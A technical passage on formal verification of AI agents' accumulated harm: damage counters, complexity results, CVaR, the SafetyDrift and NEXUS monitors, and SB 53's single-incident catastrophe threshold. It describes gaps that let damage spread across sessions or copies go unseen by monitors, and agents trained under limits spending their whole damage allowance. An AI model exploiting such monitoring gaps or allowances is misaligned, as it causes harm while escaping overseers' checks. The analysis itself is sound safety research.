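A modeller can turn a limit on accumulated damage into a reachability specification by adding a counter to the state that records how much damage the agent has done so far, and treating any state in which the counter has passed the limit as bad. A verifier built for bad states can then check the limit. The counter makes the model bigger, and the calculation can become impractically slow if the limit is very large compared with the smallest amount of damage counted.

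### Adding a damage counter

Suppose every cost is a whole number of units and the limit is L units. The construction has five steps:

1. Replace each state s with pairs (s, k), where k is the damage so far. Every run starts with k = 0.
2. When the agent acts, let s change as it did before, and add the cost of the step to k.
3. If the new total is above L, set the counter to "over" and stop counting.
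4. Make "over" absorbing.
5. Calculate the probability that a run reaches "over" within the horizon.

A run reaches "over" exactly when its accumulated cost exceeds the limit, so

Pr(C > L) = Pr(the run reaches "over")

and a bound δ on the tail probability is the same bound on the probability of reaching the bad state.

Step 4 depends on costs never being negative. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) points out that under this condition, a total that has passed the limit stays past it, so limiting the final total is the same as limiting the running total at every step. If the model included refunds, such as the one AWS gave for the DN42 scan, a run could go over the limit and come back, so the "over" state would not be absorbing.

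The steady coding agent has a 10% chance of wasting $10 on each of 1,000 tasks, and its limit is $1,200. In units of $10, the limit is 120, so the counter has 122 possible values (0 to 120, plus "over"). Adding it makes the model up to 122 times as large.

Let f(n, k) be the probability that the agent goes over the limit in its next n tasks if the counter now stands at k. Then

f(n, k) = 0.9 · f(n − 1, k) + 0.1 · f(n − 1, k + 1)

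where f is 1 once the counter is over, and f(0, k) = 0 for any k up to 120. Working up from n = 1 to n = 1,000 takes about 121,000 small sums and gives f(1000, 0) ≈ 1.7%, the same answer as the binomial formula.

The same table of values gives the risk partway through a run. An agent that has wasted $500 by the halfway point has about a 0.2% chance of going over, but one that has wasted $700 has a 46% chance. The method also works where the binomial formula doesn't, for example if some tasks are more wasteful than others or if the agent changes its behavior as the total rises.

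### Agents that can see the counter

An agent that knows its running total can do much better than one that doesn't. In an example from Haase and Kiefer, restated in tens of dollars, an agent has a budget of $50. Its first job costs $10 or $30 with equal probability. For the second job, it can choose a method that always costs $30 or a gamble that costs $10 or $60 with equal probability.

If the first job cost $10, the agent should take the sure method, for a total of $40. If the first job cost $30, the sure method would bring the total to $60, so the agent should gamble. This policy stays within budget 75% of the time. An agent that can't see what it has spent stays within budget only 50% of the time, however it chooses between the methods. The agent that can see its spending should gamble after the more expensive first job, even though the gamble costs $35 on average, because the specification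 depends only on whether the total exceeds $50.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error under safety constraints, use the counter for this reason. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, consider an agent that must never do more than Δ units of damage in any run. Their counter runs down from Δ, adding the remaining damage budget to the state, and the agent fails only if it does damage when the budget is zero.

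The original problem and the enlarged one are provably equivalent. Every policy for one corresponds to a policy for the other with the same expected reward, and either both policies meet the constraint or neither does. In the enlarged model, an agent that uses only the current state and the remaining budget can do as well as one that remembers its whole history.

Without the counter, the current state may not be enough to choose the best safe action. In one counterexample, going left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. The best policy within a damage limit of Δ goes left Δ times and then right. If a policy depends only on the original state and has any chance of going left, it has some chance of going left more than Δ times. The only safe policy of this kind goes right immediately, which earns the least reward.

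Castellano and colleagues also calculate the smallest budget with which each action can be safe:

k\*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of { d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k\*(s′, a′) }

Here d is 1 if moving from s to s′ can do damage and 0 if it can't. The maximum corresponds to the worst possible outcome, and the minimum corresponds to the agent then acting as carefully as it can. A policy is safe if and only if it never takes an action whose k\* exceeds the remaining budget.

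Suppose the coding agent may stop at any time. Stopping needs no budget, and one more task needs a budget of one unit, or $10. The agent can therefore keep working until it has wasted $1,200, and then it has to stop. This is the hard spending limit that Churchill recommends for the accounting agent. If the agent had to finish all 1,000 tasks, it would need a budget of $10,000, since it could waste $10 on every one.

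The formula depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A developer can therefore apply it without knowing that the chance of waste is 10%, but it gives a one-in-a-billion accident the same weight as an everyday one.

Sootla and colleagues extend the idea to costs of any size. Their method, Sauté RL (from "safety augmented"), also adds the remaining budget to the state, and makes every step's cost infinite once that budget falls below zero. They implement it as a wrapper around the training environment, so a developer can use it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the starting budget is part of the starting state, a policy trained with one budget can also work with others, and training on randomly chosen budgets can produce a single policy that works for a range of them.

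In practice, Sauté RL replaces the infinite cost with a large finite one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the infinite-cost solution as the finite cost grows, but for any fixed finite cost, an agent may still accept a small risk. If the cost of a step over budget is 10,000, a 1 in 100,000 chance of one such step adds only 0.1 to the expected cost, and the agent will accept that chance if doing so lowers its expected task cost by more than 0.1.

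Their formulas also discount later damage, which makes an unused budget grow:

next budget = (current budget − cost of this step) / γ

Any discounted limit has this loophole. For a task with a fixed end, a developer can close it by setting γ to 1.

A counter can also be useful without a bad state. Yu and colleagues' method limits the long-run average cost. It keeps a counter of the running excess over that limit in the state, and the counter can fall as well as rise. The method penalizes the agent when the excess grows and reverses the penalty when it shrinks. For a run of 10,000 steps, the counter has about 4 million possible values.

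### Checking a budget without building the enlarged model

Model checkers often run out of memory, and a damage counter makes this more likely. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used open-source program that avoids the problem. The user attaches costs to the actions in the original model, and Storm handles a question about a budget by running a series of checks on that model, which is smaller than one with a counter.

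The enlarged model has one layer for each amount of remaining damage budget. Because the damage counter never goes down, a run can only stay in its layer or move to one with less budget. If each step adds zero or one unit of damage, the probabilities for a budget of b units depend only on those for b and b − 1 units. A program can therefore solve the layer with no budget left, use the results to solve the layer with one unit left, and so on, without keeping all the layers in memory.

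Hahn and Hartmanns give three algorithms that avoid building the enlarged model. One updates the probabilities layer by layer, and the other two first simplify the model so that every remaining step adds exactly one unit of damage. All three assume that each step in the original model adds zero or one unit, but the modeller can split a larger amount into a chain of one-unit steps. The algorithms save memory more reliably than time because they still work through the damage limit one unit at a time.

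These algorithms also give the answer for every smaller limit without extra computation. For the steady agent, a single calculation up to $1,300 shows that the chance of going over is 47% for a limit of $1,000, 13% for $1,100, 1.7% for $1,200 and 0.1% for $1,300. This is useful when the limit is somewhat arbitrary, because a company can see how much the chance of going over changes with the limit. A company can also choose the probability it will accept and find the budget that meets it. For example, the smallest budget that this agent has at least a 99% chance of keeping to is $1,230.

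A safety proof also has to account for calculation errors. Hensel and colleagues note that the usual method for unlimited horizons, which updates the probabilities until they barely change, can stop too early and give a wrong answer without warning. Storm offers slower methods that close in on the true value from above and below, or that calculate with exact fractions.

### Turning a bad state into a cost

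The conversion in the other direction is simpler. Charge a cost of 1 when a run first enters a bad state, and nothing at any other time. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever entering one:

E[C] = Pr(bad state)

A reachability specification with bound δ is therefore the same as a cap of δ on this expected cost. Unless the bad states are absorbing, the model's state has to record whether the run has already entered one, which at most doubles the size of the model. A developer whose training method handles only expected costs can use this cap to limit the probability of deleting a database.

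The word "first" is essential because, if the model added 1 to the total for every step in a bad state, a cap of δ would limit the expected number of bad steps. By the inequality from Wachi and colleagues, the probability of a bad state would still be at most δ, but the cap might be far stricter than limiting that probability directly to δ.

If the coding agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of permanently destroying the data, the probability of a loss over 1,000 tasks is 9.5%. The expected number of tasks that end with the data gone is about 48, because an early loss is counted again after every later task. To reduce that expected number to 0.01, the agent would need a chance per task of about 1 in 50 million, roughly 500 times lower than a 1% reachability specification requires.

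Discounting can undo the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues work out what happens if both the cost of unsafe steps and the allowance for them shrink by a factor γ at each step. The probability of ever being unsafe is then at most δ times

κ = (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ) / (T + 1)

where T + 1 is the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.9999, κ is about 1.05, so a target of 1% becomes a guarantee of about 1.05%. With γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,300, and the guarantee is worthless for a 1% target. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless use some discounting because their robots learned better with it. A developer who needs the full guarantee can divide the allowance by κ, which makes the constraint stricter.

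For costs in general, a cap on the expected total limits the probability of a bad state only if entering that state is expensive. If every run that enters it costs at least m, then

Pr(bad state) ≤ E[C] / m

If an outage always costs at least $50,000 and the expected total cost is at most $1,000, the chance of an outage is at most 2%. If a leaked password has no cost in the model, a cap on the expected total cost doesn't limit the chance of a leak.

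### How hard the calculation becomes

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. Here the input is a full list of the MDP's states, actions, probabilities and costs, along with the limit. A polynomial-time method takes time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its cube. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXP, also called EXPTIME, allows exponential time, which can double with every digit added to the input.

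A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. No polynomial-time method can solve an EXP-complete problem, and most researchers believe the same is true of PSPACE-complete problems. Haase and Kiefer prove or collect the following results.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state, or the lowest expected total cost? | Polynomial time |
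| What is the largest total that any run can reach, whatever the policy? | Polynomial time |
| Does one fixed policy stay within a limit with a given probability? | In PSPACE |
| Can some policy stay within a limit with a given probability, if no state can recur before the run ends? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can some policy do so if states can recur? | At least as hard as PSPACE, at most EXP |
| Can some policy satisfy a combination of limits, such as a total of exactly $1,200, with a given probability? | EXP-complete |

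The EXP-completeness result is about combinations of limits. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is as hard with a single upper limit, the usual kind of budget, when states can recur. The difficulty remains if a verifier checks whether every possible policy stays within the limit, as it might if nobody knows what the agent will do.

The cause is that the damage counter needs a separate value for each amount up to the limit, so each binary digit added to the limit doubles the number of values. A limit of $1 billion, counted in cents, takes only 37 binary digits to write, but the counter needs 100 billion values. Storing one probability for each value, at eight bytes each, would take about 800 gigabytes for every state in the original model. A program that works layer by layer avoids this storage but must still process 100 billion layers, which takes about 28 hours at a million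 layers a second.

The questions that stay easy need only one number for each original state. For example, finding the lowest expected total requires only the expected further cost from each state, because the best action doesn't depend on past costs. Under a limit on the tail probability, the best action can depend on past costs, as in the $50 budget example, and it may differ for each of the 100 billion totals.

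Haase and Kiefer's proof for models in which no state recurs builds on this. It starts from a puzzle in which two players take turns deciding whether to add the next number on a list to a total, and the first player wants to hit a target exactly. The proof replaces the second player with coin flips and gives the agent a small chance of finishing early, proportional to what it spends. If the agent doesn't finish early, it is certain to go over budget, so the best policy spends as close to the limit as possible without passing it. A fast method for finding the agent's best chance of success would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

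Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, later settled a related problem that had been open since 1987. They prove that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a given first action gives the best chance of reaching a target within a number of steps written in binary. A step limit is a budget that each step reduces by one unit, so the problem can be this hard with a single budget and no large deductions. It differs from Haase and Kiefer's problem, which is to decide whether any policy reaches a given probability. Balaji and colleagues leave open how hard it is to decide whether any policy can reach a given expected reward.

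Certainty can be easier to check than a high probability. Balaji and colleagues note that one can decide in polynomial time whether an agent can be sure of reaching a target within a step limit. But Haase and Kiefer show that the problem is EXP-complete if the agent must also be certain of doing a minimum amount of useful work within its budget.

These results describe the worst case for exact answers, which a developer can often avoid by using coarser units. The steady agent's counter has only 122 values because its waste comes in amounts of $10. If costs vary, the developer can round each one up to a whole unit. The rounded total is never too low, so neither is the calculated risk, and each charge adds less than one unit of error. If the limit is $190,000 (about the original budget of Amazon's matching job) and there are at most 1,000 charges, units of $19 keep the total error below $19,000,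 or 10% of the limit. The counter then needs about 10,000 values, compared with 19 million if it counted in cents. Rounding works less well for an agent that makes millions of tiny payments, because the errors add up.

A developer who has already trained an agent can instead estimate its risk by simulation, because the agent's policy is fixed. The simulation only has to store the current damage total, which takes 37 bits even for the billion-dollar limit. Simulating the steady agent 10,000 times would estimate its 1.7% risk to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Simulation gives statistical evidence, which is weaker than a proof, and it is slow for rare events. Being 95% confident that a risk is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

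### Several kinds of damage, CVaR and hidden states

An agent may have separate limits on money, staff time and computing power. Each limit needs its own counter, and the sizes multiply, so three counters with 122 values each have about 1.8 million combinations. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives a method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the query, meaning the number of limits and the digits needed to write them. The method therefore suits large models with a few simple limits. In general, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

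If costs can be negative as well as positive, the problem with several kinds of cost becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case. Negative costs also mean that "over" is no longer absorbing. Since a total can always recover, each counter may have to store ever larger numbers.

Randour and colleagues also show that an agent may have to choose at random to meet several limits. Suppose an agent can work in two ways, one that wastes only money and one that wastes only staff time. The specification requires that at least half of all runs waste little money and that at least half waste little staff time. An agent that always works the same way fails one requirement, but an agent that picks between the two ways by flipping a coin at the start of each run meets both.

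Their limits apply to each kind of damage separately. If each of three limits has a 1% chance of being exceeded, the chance that at least one is exceeded could be as high as 3%. To control the overall chance, a modeller can define a single bad state that a run enters as soon as any damage counter exceeds its limit.

CVaR, the average total over the worst fraction of runs, needs a different counter. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show how to limit CVaR in polynomial time when a run's value is a long-run average or depends only on which final state the run reaches first. Limiting CVaR for several kinds of value at once is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely. They don't solve the problem for summed costs and cite only an approximate method for it.

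For a run of limited length, a damage counter can solve this problem by making the total damage part of the final state. But the counter can't stop at the damage limit, because CVaR depends on how far the worst runs exceed it. The steady agent's counter would have to go from 0 to 1,000 units, which takes 1,001 values instead of 122, and the calculation time is polynomial only in the size of this larger model.

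Hensel and colleagues report that if the agent sees only part of the state, for instance because its cloud bill arrives a day late, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the probability of reaching a bad state stays below a given threshold. Storm can still calculate upper and lower bounds on that probability by approximating an infinite model whose states are probability distributions over the original states.

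## What is lost when gradual harm becomes a bad state

A damage counter gives the exact probability that the total damage in a run exceeds a limit. A specification built on that probability doesn't account for how far the damage falls below or above the limit, and it gives the agent little reason to avoid damage below it. Someone also has to choose the limit, often arbitrarily. A counter that only rises can't record repairs, and one that restarts with each run can't show the total over many runs.

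### How SafetyDrift turns risk into a bad state

SafetyDrift, which Dhodapkar and Pishori published in March 2026, is a useful case to test because it turns a gradual build-up of risk into one absorbing state. Its safety state has three parts:

- Data exposure (d) is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials, such as passwords.
- Tool access (t) is the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used so far, on a four-level scale from reading files to using the network.
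- Reversibility (r) is how far anyone can undo the agent's actions, on a three-level scale.

If the agent's next action has levels d′, t′ and r′, the new state is

(max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′)

Exposure and tool access never go down. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into the five risk levels. For example, an agent that reads customers' personal details is at MILD. If it then runs code, it moves to ELEVATED, and if it then emails someone outside the company, it reaches VIOLATED. A monitor that looked at each action separately might approve all three.

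Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated tasks about nine times each, for a total of 357 runs.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |

The 100% may be too high. The labels depend on which tools the agent used and which files it read, so an agent that removed all the personal details before sending an email could still count as having leaked them.

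In the fitted model, a violation is certain in the long run only because an agent can never return to a lower level and there is no state for a finished task. At CRITICAL, the level just below VIOLATED, an agent has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and otherwise stays at CRITICAL. If it also had a 12% chance of finishing its task at each step, roughly what an average run of eight steps implies, its chance of ever committing a violation from CRITICAL would fall from 100% to 7/(7 + 12), or about 37%.

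Over an unlimited horizon, the chance of a violation is 100% for both a task with a 0.1% chance per step and one with a 30% chance per step. Within five steps, the figures are 0.5% and 83%. SafetyDrift's five-step figures also differ clearly between types of task. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation is 85.1% from the MILD level and 96.9% from ELEVATED. In data handling it is between 56% and 67% from every level, and in the two technical categories it is below 5%.

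Even five-step figures can mislead if the state leaves out something important. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all the tasks, MILD looked more dangerous than CRITICAL (46.3% against 29.5%), because agents at MILD were more often doing communication tasks. Within each task category, higher levels were more dangerous, as expected.

### The amount of damage

SafetyDrift records the highest level of exposure so far rather than a running total. An agent that reads one customer's details has the same exposure level as one that reads a million customers', and emailing either set to an outsider leads to the same VIOLATED state.

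A damage counter keeps a total, but the specification depends only on whether that total is over the limit. Suppose an agent may have at most a 0.5% chance of doing more than 100 units of damage in a run. One agent does 99 units in every run, and another does 101 units in 1% of runs and none in the rest. The first agent passes because it never goes over the limit. The second fails because it goes over too often, although it does only about 1,010 units of damage over 1,000 runs, compared with 99,000 for the first.

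This verdict is right if the harm really happens at 100 units. The research group from the earlier example has $10,000 and needs $4,000 to finish its project. If each unit is $60, the constant agent wastes $5,940 every time, and the group can always finish. The occasional agent wastes $6,060 in 1% of runs, and each of those runs ends the project. If the group cares only about finishing, it should choose the constant agent. But if the harm is wasted money in general, or wasted staff time, nothing special happens between 99 and 101 units, and the verdict is absurd.

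A specification can also contain more than one requirement. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study combinations of limits on CVaR, expected value and tail probability. Adding a cap of 10 units on average damage would reject the constant agent, and the occasional agent would still fail.

### The incentive to use up the allowance

Developers often train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping total damage within a limit. Damage counts against the agent only if it might take the total over the limit. Suppose the steady coding agent has wasted $300 after 950 of its 1,000 tasks, and its limit is $1,200. Each remaining task can waste at most $10, so the total can't pass $800. If training rewarded only speed within the limit, the agent's best policy would be to waste $10 on every remaining task, even if that saved only one second each time.

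In the example from Castellano and colleagues, going left earns a reward but does damage, and the best policy uses the whole damage allowance, however large it is. Raising the limit from 10 units to 1,000 would therefore raise the damage by the same amount. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) studies a broad class of problems with this conflict between reward and damage, in which the action with the highest immediate reward always does some damage.

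*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program learned to choose between controllers while keeping the average overshoot within a budget. With budgets of 1, 1.5 and 2 centimeters, the program used the whole allowance, and the average overshoot settled at the budget each time. The method assigns overshoot an internal penalty, which was 0.11 for a budget of 2 centimeters and 6.04 for a budget of half a centimeter. The penalty reflects how tight the budget is, not how much harm a centimeter does, which was presumably the same in both cases. The budget was on an average, so the incentive problem affects limits in general, not only bad states.

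Language-model agents don't always use all the resources they are allowed. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to complete simulated tasks on a budget, and told them at every turn how much was left. The trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger. But when the budget covered calls to other software, the number of calls depended mostly on how hard the task was. Some of the extra use was worthwhile, since agents that used more resources generally solved more tasks.

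One remedy is to penalize damage from the first unit as well as limiting the total. Lamb and colleagues' results suggest that this need not make an agent much worse at its job. They measured how often agents succeeded within budget and compared each kind of reward with the best one at that budget. A reward that penalized resource use from the first action fell short by 3.75 percentage points on average, and one that gave nothing if the agent went over budget fell short by 3.33. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so the difference could be chance.

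A penalty for damage, however, requires someone to decide how much reward to subtract for each unit of damage. If nobody used the limit to train or select the agent, and a verifier only checks it afterward, the agent has had no opportunity to adapt to the limit, so the problem doesn't arise.

### The choice of limit

The verdict on the constant and occasional agents depends on both the damage limit and the allowed chance of exceeding it.

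| Damage limit | Constant agent's chance of exceeding it | Occasional agent's chance of exceeding it | Which agents pass if the allowed chance is 0.5% | Which agents pass if the allowed chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 100% | 1% | Neither | Occasional only |
| 100 units | 0% | 1% | Constant only | Both |
| 110 units | 0% | 0% | Both | Both |

Someone who wanted either agent to pass could find a reasonable-sounding specification that it meets. A small change in the specification reverses the steady coding agent's result just as easily. If a company accepts a 1% chance of going over budget, the agent fails with a budget of $1,220 and passes with one of $1,230, a difference of one wasteful task in 1,000.

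SafetyDrift has a similar problem with a probability threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. In communication tasks, the MILD level qualifies at 85.1%. That estimate comes from about 80 runs, far too few to distinguish 85.1% from 84.9%.

One defense of a fixed limit is that any rule that leads to a yes-or-no decision needs a cutoff, and laws that apply only above a certain amount of damage have one too. A company can also check whether its decision changes across a range of limits. If an agent passes at every limit anyone would seriously propose, it doesn't matter that the chosen one was arbitrary.

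Another way to soften the cutoff is to make the bad state more likely as the damage grows. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) describes such a method for training a controller to catch a tumbling object and stop its spin. Each time the controller breaks a constraint, it may lose all its later reward, with a probability proportional to how badly it broke the constraint. For less important constraints, that probability stays below 100%, which leaves room to recover from a mistake.

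One could apply the same idea to total damage by giving each run a 0.1% chance of entering the bad state for every unit of damage. The constant agent would enter it in 9.9% of runs and the occasional agent in about 0.1%, which is a sensible ranking. But as long as no run exceeds 1,000 units, the probability of the bad state is the average damage divided by 1,000, so limiting that probability has the same weakness as capping expected damage.

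### Damage that people repair

If an agent reads a company's main password, SafetyDrift keeps the agent's exposure at the highest level for the rest of the run, even if staff change the password a minute later. This rule is correct for a leak, which nobody can undo. When the rule is wrong, it overstates the danger, which is usually safer than understating it.

Over a long run, though, a counter that never goes down becomes useless. The earlier agent, for example, adds one security flaw a week. A limit of 100 flaws in total would stop it in its 101st week, even if the staff fixed every flaw within days and the software never had more than one at a time.

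A modeller can count unrepaired damage instead. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, analyze agents with a limited resource, such as battery power, that runs down as they act and can be fully restored in certain "reload" states. Running out is still a bad state, so a verifier can check for it. Blahoudek and colleagues show how to find, in polynomial time, a policy under which the agent is certain never to run out and to keep returning to some goal forever.

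For software flaws, the battery would be the number of further flaws the company can tolerate, and a reload would be a security review. This works only if the review finds every flaw. If each review misses a tenth of them, the model's battery still resets to full while missed flaws accumulate in the real software. Counting only unrepaired damage also leaves out harm done before the repair, such as three weeks when customers couldn't use the service.

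### Damage spread over many runs

An agent that does 60 units of damage in each of 20 runs does 1,200 units in total. If its counter restarts with every run and the limit is 100, it never reaches the limit. The same happens if 20 copies of the agent each do 60 units on the same day and each copy has its own counter.

Many real safeguards have this gap. According to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), they typically judge each message alone, with no record of earlier sessions or of other agents working on the same job. Treating sessions as separate can also be wrong because agents may carry information from one to the next. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran agents with and without lasting memory through the same sequences of emails, and the agents with memory gave more unsafe responses in total. The mix of emails changed along the way, so the running totals don't show how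 much of the risk came from the memory building up.

A monitor can catch far more dangerous steps when it keeps a record for longer. *NEXUS* (2026) tested a monitor on 120 multi-step sessions written for the test. When the monitor judged each step alone, it caught none of the 95 dangerous steps. With a memory of the session so far, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in the 25 harmless sessions. The memory included a running total of costs and three other records, so it is unclear how much the total contributed. The memory also covered only one session at a time.

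A limit on each run also limits the total if someone caps the number of runs. If 100 runs can each waste at most $1,200, together they can waste at most $120,000. But if anyone can start another run, the limit on each one doesn't limit the total.

### How useful the simplification is

Despite these losses, a simple model with one bad state may be good enough to act on. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that updates the safety state before each action, looks up the chance of a violation within the next few steps for that type of task, and intervenes if the chance is too high. They tested it on 72 runs they hadn't used to fit the model.

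| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

SafetyDrift's monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. It took less than a microsecond per step, while the language models took more than half a second.

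Much of this success may come from distinguishing types of task. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged only the communication and data-handling runs, and flagged all of them, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). Those rates are almost the same as the monitor's, though the rule uses no information about what the agent does. The results are therefore good evidence that a coarse model can identify which kinds of work need supervision, but much weaker evidence that it can identify which data-handling run will go wrong.

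Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested the Markov assumption, which here means that the next risk level depends only on the current one. The assumption is strictly false, since a model using only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a model that also used the previous level and 83.6% for one that used the previous two. But a monitor built on the model with one previous level had exactly the same detection and false-alarm rates as the original, so the extra history did not improve monitoring in this test. One would also expect this if the type of task largely determined the results.

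### Five possible repairs

Each of the following changes addresses some of the losses, but none removes the incentive to do damage that the specification allows. Removing that incentive requires a penalty on every unit of damage.

| Change | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Several thresholds | Amount and incentive, in part | Placement, recovery, scope |
| Reporting the whole distribution of damage | Amount, placement | Incentive, recovery, scope |
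| CVaR | Amount, in the worst runs | Incentive, placement, recovery, scope |
| A counter that decays | Recovery, if the damage really fades at that rate | Amount, incentive, placement, scope |
| A counter shared across runs | Scope | Amount, incentive, placement, recovery |

A specification with several thresholds might let an agent exceed 10 units of damage in at most 20% of runs, 50 units in at most 5% and 100 units in at most 2%. The occasional agent passes and the constant agent fails. An agent that used these allowances in full would cause 10 units of damage in 80% of runs, 50 units in 15% and 100 units in 3%, which adds 18.5 units to its average damage. If only the 100-unit threshold applied, it could cause 100 units in 98% of runs, which adds 98. Neither specification limits damage in the worst 2% of runs, and using several thresholds means justifying three arbitrary numbers instead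 of one.

Reporting the whole distribution of damage avoids choosing thresholds in advance. Anyone who saw that one agent always does 99 units of damage and the other almost always does none would know which to prefer. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) similarly estimates a distribution over when a violation will first occur in a conversation between a user and a language model, giving a probability for each of the next several turns and for any later time. Its method anticipated 88.3% of violations. However, a verifier can't prove that an agent meets a specification until somebody decides which distributions are acceptable.

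CVaR, the average damage over the worst fraction of runs, summarizes the part of the distribution that matters most for safety, but the fraction chosen can change which agent passes. The constant agent's CVaR is 99 units for any fraction, since all its runs are the same. The occasional agent's is 101 units for the worst 1% of runs but about 20 for the worst 5%. With a limit of 100 units on the worst 1%, the constant agent passes and the occasional one fails, as under the original specification. With a limit of 50 units on the worst 5%, the occasional agent passes and the constant one fails.

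An agent may also be unable to do its job within a CVaR limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard methods for training agents safely on simulated navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per run. One method met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but the worst 10% of its runs averaged 139. Across all methods and tasks, the worst 10% of runs averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

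Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter training methods, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state. On one navigation task, none of the 17 versions they compared brought the worst 10% of runs within budget. As the penalties grew, the agents almost stopped making progress on the task, and their worst runs were still far over budget. On simulated running tasks, several methods met the limit and still performed well. Runs that were both safe and successful were common in the running tasks and rare in the navigation tasks, which may explain the difference, but the two sets of tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

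According to *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023), if repairs can lower total damage, checking a CVaR limit is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, an unsolved problem about number sequences.

A decaying counter shrinks over time whether or not anyone repairs the damage. Suppose an agent does 10 units of damage a week and the counter loses half its value each week. The counter levels off at 20, so a limit of 100 never takes effect, even though the agent does 520 units of damage in a year. If people repair half of the outstanding damage each week, 20 is the correct figure for what remains. If they repair nothing, the counter understates the damage by 500 units at the end of the year.

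Counting only recent events has the same weakness. The monitor in *SafeHarness* (2026) tracks the share of recent actions that break a rule and switches to closer checks when that share exceeds 30%. The monitor catches a sudden burst in an otherwise clean session, which an average over the whole session might hide, but it isn't designed to add up slow damage.

Never letting the counter fall is also only a partial solution. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Does Not Compose* that a decaying risk score stops restricting an agent after a fixed quiet period, while a score that never falls can keep the agent from finishing legitimate work unless someone can clear it. The best time to lower a counter is therefore when a person has confirmed a repair.

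A shared counter adds up the damage from all runs and copies. It can be much stricter than separate counters without stopping more agents by accident. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of the steady coding agent, each with 1,000 tasks. Each copy needs a budget of $1,230 to have a 99% chance of staying within it, which adds up to $123,000. A shared budget needs to be only about $102,200 for the same chance, because copies that waste less than average offset those that waste more. If a faulty update then makes every copy waste $1,150, no copy exceeds its own budget, but the total of $115,000 is well over the shared one.

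The shared figure depends on the copies normally wasting money independently, and the company has to update the counter before any copy takes its next action. One badly behaved copy can also use up everyone's allowance and stop the other 99, perhaps halfway through work that is dangerous to interrupt. A counter that covers all of one company's agents still leaves out the damage that other companies' agents do to the same people.

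## Single-incident thresholds in AI law

A damage counter that restarts with every run can't show harm spread over many runs. Laws in California and New York have a similar gap because both define a catastrophe by the damage from a single incident.

### California's definition as a bad state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

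- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

This is a bad state with a damage counter inside each incident. If Dᵢ is the property damage from incident i, SB 53 sets the first of these two conditions, whereas a limit on accumulated damage would set the second:

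max(D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ) > $1 billion

D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ > $1 billion

A developer that keeps the total damage from all incidents below $1 billion also keeps each incident below $1 billion, but incidents that are each below that threshold can still add up to more than $1 billion.

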